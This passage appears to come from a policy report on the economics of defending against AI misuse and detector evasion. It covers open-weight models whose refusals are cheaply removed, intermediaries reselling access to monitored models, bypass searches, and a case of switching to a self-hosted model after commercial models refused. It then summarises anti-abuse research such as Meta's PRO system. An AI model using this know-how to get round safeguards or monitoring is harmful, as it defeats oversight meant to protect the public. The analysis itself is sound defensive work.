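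Novices can also use models with public weights. A person who runs one privately sends no queries to a provider, so nobody can monitor the requests or ban the account. The developer can't repair a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and a user can leave out any separate detectors. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is one defence that stays in the weights. In October 2026 AISI found it effective in open protein models, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

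Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines who benefits when a developer releases a model's weights. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who can steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunists, who act only when access is easy. If an actor finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance of still having none after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), and releasing the weights helps the actor only in that case. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so release at that date adds only 39% of the capability's full value for them. An opportunist with no other route gains all of it. Keeping a model behind monitored access therefore holds back the least resourceful people most, until someone else releases a comparable model.

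Commey also finds that removable safeguards can be worth having. Sophisticated users will remove them, but some opportunists won't bother or won't know how. The baseline assumes, for illustration, that such safeguards prevent 62% of the opportunistic misuse that would follow an almost unrestricted release, and that monitored access prevents 96%. The 62% figure may be too high if altered copies are easy to find, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the result, just as they could share a bypass.

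Hardware still limits some novices. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large open model, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, but the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Novices can avoid the hardware cost by renting a hosted copy of a large open model, but the hosting company can then see their requests. Fees for hosted models are low. Commey cites AISI estimates that a long simulated cyber attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus at list prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

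Attackers can also buy access to a monitored model through an intermediary, which Commey lists among the ways around a restricted release. The company's detectors still apply, but the account belongs to the intermediary, who can replace it and pass the cost on to customers. If several customers share an account, their requests are mixed in one history, which makes tracking individual users less reliable.

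The clearest documented case of a blocked user switching models involves a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems when commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. Its staff finished the work on GLM 5.2, an open model they ran themselves. They had the skill and equipment to switch at short notice. A novice might take longer or give up, but no published study appears to measure how often novices do either after an AI company blocks them.

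### When one success is enough

Someone who wants to kill many people does not need the attack to pay for itself, so costs stop them only if they lack the money, skill or patience to continue.

The average result is also less informative. In the example of the 100 novices, the safeguards removed 88% of what the unprotected model added, which would be an excellent result against spam. But the chance of at least one success in a year would be 56%, compared with 99% for the unprotected model and 30% with no AI model at all. If each success could kill thousands of people, the company would need much stronger evidence than it would for fraud, but it would have to rely on guesses about a few unusually persistent people. Those people are also the least affected by work that has to be done only once. A ten-day search for a reusable bypass takes up half the time of a novice who gives up after 20 days,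 but an eighteenth of the time of one who persists for 180.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits poorly when a few requests can cause great harm. If a plan needs only five answers, a delay of one day per answer adds five days. A company that takes a month to fix a bypass may also be too late if the attacker needs the bypass for only a few days.

However, this attacker can lose more than an account over a flagged query. In the safety case, a person reviews the most serious incidents and reports the user to the authorities. Someone planning a mass attack needs to stay unnoticed, so even a small chance of being reported may discourage them from making a few trial requests. This deterrent is weaker for people who don't care what happens to them afterwards, and it disappears for anyone who can run a capable model at home.

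Delay is valuable in itself when the possible harm is this large. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it, when governments and companies can prepare for attacks they can't prevent for good. For cyber attacks, the buffer is short and shrinking. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

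## When does raising the attacker's costs pay for the defender?

A defence can make attacks unprofitable and still cost the defender more than the attacks would have. The money attackers spend on getting past a check goes to CAPTCHA solvers and SIM-card sellers, so the defender benefits only if some attackers stop or do less harm. The reduction in harm has to cover everything the check costs the defender and its users.

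### The defender's bill

In *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), Wilson, Goh and colleagues at Meta list the main costs of fighting abuse there as staff who handle appeals, users who leave, friction for those who stay, and hardware. They note that a site could end all abuse by blocking everyone.

The hardware to store a user's past queries may cost only cents a month. Mistakes cost more because a large site makes so many of them. If a detector wrongly bans 10,000 people, a tenth of them appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes, staff spend 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person. Training a detector to resist evasion can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a site that delays its response must tolerate the harm done in the meantime.

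A check can cost each attacker far more than each user and still lose money. Suppose a site has 10 million legitimate users and 10,000 attackers. A new check costs each attacker $5 and each user 2 cents' worth of time. It drives away 40% of the attackers, each of whom would have done $20 of harm, and 1 in 1,000 legitimate users, at a loss of $30 each. In the last column, the site checks only accounts flagged by a detector that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate users.

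| | Check everyone | Check flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $80,000 | $64,000 |
| Users' time | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Users who leave | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| Net result | −$420,000 | +$59,000 |

Each attacker pays 250 times as much as each legitimate user, but legitimate users outnumber attackers 1,000 to one. Checking everyone costs 5 cents per legitimate user and prevents only 0.8 cents of harm. Checking only those the detector flags is worthwhile because it spares 99% of legitimate users, even though the detector misses a fifth of the attackers.

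In these figures, all the harm from attackers who leave the site counts as prevented. If three-quarters of them moved to other sites and did as much harm there, the targeted check would prevent only $16,000 of harm overall, though harm on the original site would still fall by $64,000.

### Choosing a response for each account

Operators usually write fixed rules for what happens once a detector's score passes a threshold. Wilson and colleagues built a system, Predictive Response Optimization (PRO), that chooses a response for each suspicious account. It can disable the account temporarily, end its sessions so that the owner has to log in again, set a challenge such as a CAPTCHA or a texted code, or take no action for now. It works in four steps:

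1. For each possible action, models predict how much abuse the account will commit over the following period and how the action will affect a legitimate owner. They use facts such as the account's age, its recent requests and earlier actions against it.
2. The system adds up these predictions using weights that act as an exchange rate between harms. In a spam filter, a weight of 5 would mean that blocking one legitimate post is as bad as letting through five spam posts.
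3. It usually picks the action with the best predicted total, but sometimes tries one whose effects are uncertain. Without such trials, Meta wouldn't learn that a new challenge works or that attackers have beaten an old one.
4. Meta retrains the models daily and adjusts the weights to keep the total cost to users within a budget.

Meta tested PRO in 2023 against bots that scrape (copy in bulk) users' information. The test covered accounts that at least one detector had scored above a threshold at which 90% of flagged accounts are automated. Meta randomly assigned half of these accounts to PRO and half to its existing rules. Each group had about 546,000 accounts on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. The table gives averages per account over 14 days. The scraping figures give more weight to requests that returned more personal information.

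| | Existing rules | PRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: scraping requests | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59.2% |
| Instagram: days active | 2.94 | 2.98 | +1.4% |
| Instagram: bug reports per 1,000 accounts | 2.50 | 2.80 | +12% (not significant) |
| Facebook: scraping requests | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% |
| Facebook: days active | 3.26 | 3.25 | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Facebook: bug reports per 1,000 accounts | 1.20 | 0.96 | −20% (not significant) |

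PRO's gain was larger on Instagram than on Facebook, mostly because it replaced a cruder rule there. Instagram's old rule disabled accounts above a certain score and left all others alone. Facebook's rules already sent some suspected accounts through an account-recovery process instead of disabling them. Meta had also spent less time tuning PRO on Facebook. An operator that already has good rules should therefore expect a gain closer to Facebook's than to Instagram's 59%.

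Wilson and colleagues conclude that PRO did not harm users, but the test was a weak check on this. Most of the accounts tested were automated, so the averages could hide harm to the people the detectors had wrongly flagged. If those people made up a tenth of the accounts and were as active as the rest, a 5% fall in their activity would lower the average by only 0.5%, which the Facebook result doesn't rule out.

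The measured fall in scraping may also be exaggerated, because someone with accounts in both groups could have moved work from the accounts that PRO obstructed to the others.

Shortly before the main test, Meta ran a separate one on Instagram in which PRO also took the price of text messages into account. Spending on messages fell by 80% with no significant change in scraping, because PRO reserved texted codes for the accounts where they worked best. Many of the codes Meta had been paying for evidently stopped no more abuse than a cheaper challenge would have.

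Another test added a warning that suspected bots had to acknowledge before continuing. Scraping fell by 15% over two weeks, and PRO used the warning 13% of the time. A month later it used the warning only 4% of the time, because some scrapers had learned to get past it almost immediately. Total scraping still fell by 24% over that month, though that figure has no comparison group.

PRO protects users only from the harms Meta measures. When Meta saw signs that the system was too harsh on people using Instagram through a mobile browser, it had the system count harm to their activity separately. Their active days rose by 68% in a before-and-after comparison, and scraping fell by 12%. Wilson and colleagues say that legitimate "power users", whose heavy use looks automated, are too few to affect the overall figures, so those figures could miss harm to them.

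### When attackers imitate ordinary users

PRO learns about attackers' reactions after they happen. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* instead works out where the contest settles if both sides anticipate each other. The attacker chooses a behaviour, such as how often to click on an advert, earns a reward that depends on it, and pays a fixed cost if detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays for false positives. Flagging a behaviour is worthwhile for the defender when

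*p* × *a* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *u* × *F*

Here *p* is the share of users who are attackers, *a* is the share of attackers who behave this way and *u* is the share of ordinary users who do. *D* is what the attacker loses by being detected, which the model also counts as the defender's gain, and *F* is the loss from a false positive.

In the paper's numerical example, one user in five is an attacker, *D* is 120 and *F* is 140. Flagging a behaviour is then worthwhile if it is more than 4.7 times as common among attackers as among ordinary users. If only one user in a thousand were an attacker, the behaviour would have to be 1,166 times as common. On a large site where attackers are this rare, a behaviour can therefore be much more common among attackers than among ordinary users and still not be worth flagging.

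In equilibrium, attackers choose the most rewarding behaviours and, over most of that range, use them in the same proportions as ordinary users do. The defender picks the detection threshold at random each time, because attackers would stay just below a fixed one. The chance of detection then rises with the reward, by enough that attackers gain nothing by choosing a more rewarding attack. If an attacker loses 120 when detected, an attack that earns 12 more than another has to carry a detection risk 10 percentage points higher, which adds 12 to the expected loss.

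Detection is a weaker deterrent for attackers who have little to lose. If being caught costs them only a one-dollar account, even certain detection can't offset more than a dollar of extra reward. The model also treats attackers as keeping the reward when they are caught. According to the paper, this is reasonable for fake news and malicious apps, because the harm comes before detection, but not for blocked spam. An operator who can stop an attack before it pays off deters attackers more than the model predicts.

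### Training a detector against a budget

An operator can also train the detector to be expensive to evade. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2023), Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso put a price on each change an attacker might make. In their card payment data, for example, an attacker could pay to use a different type of card, email domain or device. The attacker could alter nearly every payment in the test to fool an undefended neural network, at an average profit of about $125. The researchers then trained the network on examples altered within a fixed budget.

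| Attacker's budget assumed in training | Accuracy on unaltered payments |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| $1 | 73% |
| $3 | 72% |
| $10 | 69% |
| $30 | 66% |

Training the detector against an attacker with a $30 budget worked against attackers who spent no more than that. But discarding the three details an attacker could change would have been better, because a detector without them was 68.5% accurate and no attacker could evade it by changing those details, whatever their budget.

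Kireev and colleagues also trained models to limit an attacker's profit, which focuses protection on the most valuable attacks. A model trained with a profit limit of $500 was 75% accurate, and one with a limit of $100 was 70% accurate. On a set of loan applications, the loosest limit cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without reducing accuracy. For a defender who mainly fears large losses, limiting profit is much better than trying to stop every attack.

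Both methods depend on good guesses about attackers. On the loan data, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 could still make high profits against a model trained for a budget of 10. The prices came from hypothetical scenarios. The experiment also let attackers query the model freely and see its exact score. A real attacker who loses accounts to flagged queries would therefore find evasion more expensive.

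### When to stop short of deterrence

Even if a defender can deter an attack, a cheaper, partial defence may be the better choice. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who invests first and an attacker who sees the investment and then decides how hard to try. ("Stackelberg" is the economists' term for a game in which one side commits first.) The two sides race to find a flaw in an AI system. If the defender finds it first, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker does, they profit until the defender repairs it. The attacker doesn't search at all when

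*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

- *m* is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes flaws before anyone exploits them.
- *μ* is the rate of repair after a break-in, so the average break-in lasts 1/*μ*.
- *v* is what the attacker earns per unit of time while the flaw stays usable.
- *r* is how quickly a unit of the attacker's effort finds flaws.
- *c* is the price of that unit of effort.

The condition follows from the attacker's first small unit of effort. That unit gives the attacker a probability of about *r*/*m* of winning the race, and winning is worth *v*/*μ*. If the product is no more than *c*, no effort is worthwhile, because later units are worth less than the first.

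Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the model with invented values. They set *v* to 4 and set *r*, *c* and the defender's starting rates to 1. The defender loses 8 per unit of time during a break-in. In one of their cases, raising *m* by 1 costs 1.5 and raising *μ* by 1 costs 2. The defender then has these options in the model.

| | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra investment | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
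| Best partial defence | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Full deterrence | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

Full deterrence costs the defender less than doing nothing, but the partial defence costs even less, at 3.03, although it lets one flaw in three lead to a break-in. If the attacker's search cost *c* doubles, full deterrence costs only 1.40 and becomes the best option. A measure that doubles *c* is therefore worth up to 1.63 to this defender. Paying more than that would still make the attacker's search harder, but it would leave the defender worse off than keeping the partial defence.

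Faster repair, like blocking an evasion sooner, gives the attacker less time to profit, though it doesn't stop a detector from being evaded. The model otherwise fits detectors poorly, because it describes a race to find one flaw that disappears once the defender fixes it. A detector usually has many possible evasions, and blocking one leaves the others open.

That problem is smaller when one repair blocks a whole family of evasions. In another part of the paper, a tester draws attacks at random and the defender repairs each one found. With 1,000 possible attacks, finding and repairing all of them takes about 7,500 draws on average if each repair blocks only one attack, but about 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family.

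### Do detectors need to be robust?

A model is robust if attackers can't reliably force it into the mistakes they want. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies shouldn't pay for robustness yet. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

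Whether a robust model is worth using depends on how the extra errors it makes on ordinary inputs compare with the attacks it prevents. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. The defender can therefore give up less than one percentage point of accuracy, even before counting the cost of training.

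The answer changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. This table applies the same comparison to other cases, showing how many percentage points of accuracy a company could give up before the robust model became the worse choice.

| A successful attack costs | 1 input in 1,000 is an attack | 1 input in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The same as an ordinary error | 0.1 | 0.95 |
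| 10 times as much | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 times as much | 8.6 | 48 |

The image classifier that Chen and colleagues trained against evasions lost 6.8 points of accuracy. A loss of that size would be acceptable in only three of these six cases.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures that don't involve the model, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or adding hand-written rules. Retraining the model regularly also stops old evasions from working. They review eight reported attacks and find that defending against most of them didn't require a robust model. In one, fraudsters used stolen photos and faked videos to fool a Chinese government face-recognition system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Their proposed fix is fingerprints or in-person registration. The clearest case where a robust model was needed was an antivirus product that anyone could install and study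 at home.

The paper's argument allows more exceptions than its title suggests. Raff and colleagues rate evasion by attackers with limited knowledge of the model as "realistic". They recommend robust models for banks, for governments, and for companies whose models other businesses build on. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as ordinary security improves. Many fraud and malware detectors would be among the exceptions.

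*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that attacks will stay rare. In its model, AI makes attacks more potent and helps attackers adapt to whatever the defender has installed. The more the defender has invested, the more attackers can gain from adapting.

For example, suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time without a defence and 17% of the time with one. Attackers then adopt AI that makes their attacks 50% more potent and halves the effect of the defence. By Bono's formula, the success rate rises to 60% without the defence and 33% with it. The defence now stops 27 attacks in every 100, down from 33.

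In the cases Bono plots, the defender's best response to more attacker AI is always to invest more, even when the return is lower. If AI wears down the defence slowly, a moderate investment makes AI-assisted attacks unprofitable and attackers stop using them. If AI wears it down quickly, both sides keep spending heavily.

Bono thinks defenders gain most by combining warnings from different systems. If a company divides a fixed capacity to analyse warnings among ten systems, and each system learns only from its own warnings, the attacker's effort is ten times as effective relative to the defender's as it would be against a single system. If every warning helps protect all ten, this tenfold disadvantage disappears. The model leaves out the cost of sharing the warnings. Bono also argues, informally rather than from the model, that companies spend too much on private defences that push attackers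 towards others and too little on sharing information.

### What would settle the dispute

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Raff and colleagues object to one expensive kind of model, while Bono considers investment in AI-based security generally. If attackers can quickly make a robust model less effective, that strengthens the case against buying one.

Raff and colleagues treat the attack rate as fixed, and as low for most companies. In Bono's model, by contrast, attackers invest according to the return they expect, and cheaper AI leads them to invest more. A company that skipped robust training because attacks were rare might then see them become common.

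Faster adaptation would also weaken the cheaper measures. Suppose a company retrains its detector every 13 weeks. An attacker who needs ten weeks to build a new evasion can use it for three weeks before the next retraining. If AI cuts the work to one week, the attacker can use the evasion for twelve. Riot's experience with home-made cheats suggests that this kind of work has become much easier, but Bono's paper contains no data on attacks, and eight case studies can't show how common attacks are.

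Companies could measure the attack rate by having experts examine a random sample of inputs, as Raff and colleagues recommend. As with an attacker's validation tests, if 299 randomly chosen inputs contain no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Repeating the audit every few months would show whether the rate was rising as AI became cheaper. The sample has to include inputs that the detector confidently passed, which the phishing logs described earlier left out. Even experts may not recognise a well-made evasion. The company would also need to record what each successful attack cost, since the table above depends as much on that as on the attack rate.

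Measuring how quickly a defence loses its effect takes a long experiment. An operator could give one group of accounts a robust detector and another an ordinary detector with a cheaper check, then compare harm, false positives and total cost over a year. Meta's warning challenge shows why two weeks would be too short. The operator would have to assign whole countries or separate services to each group instead of single accounts, because attackers could otherwise move between groups, as scrapers may have done in the PRO test.
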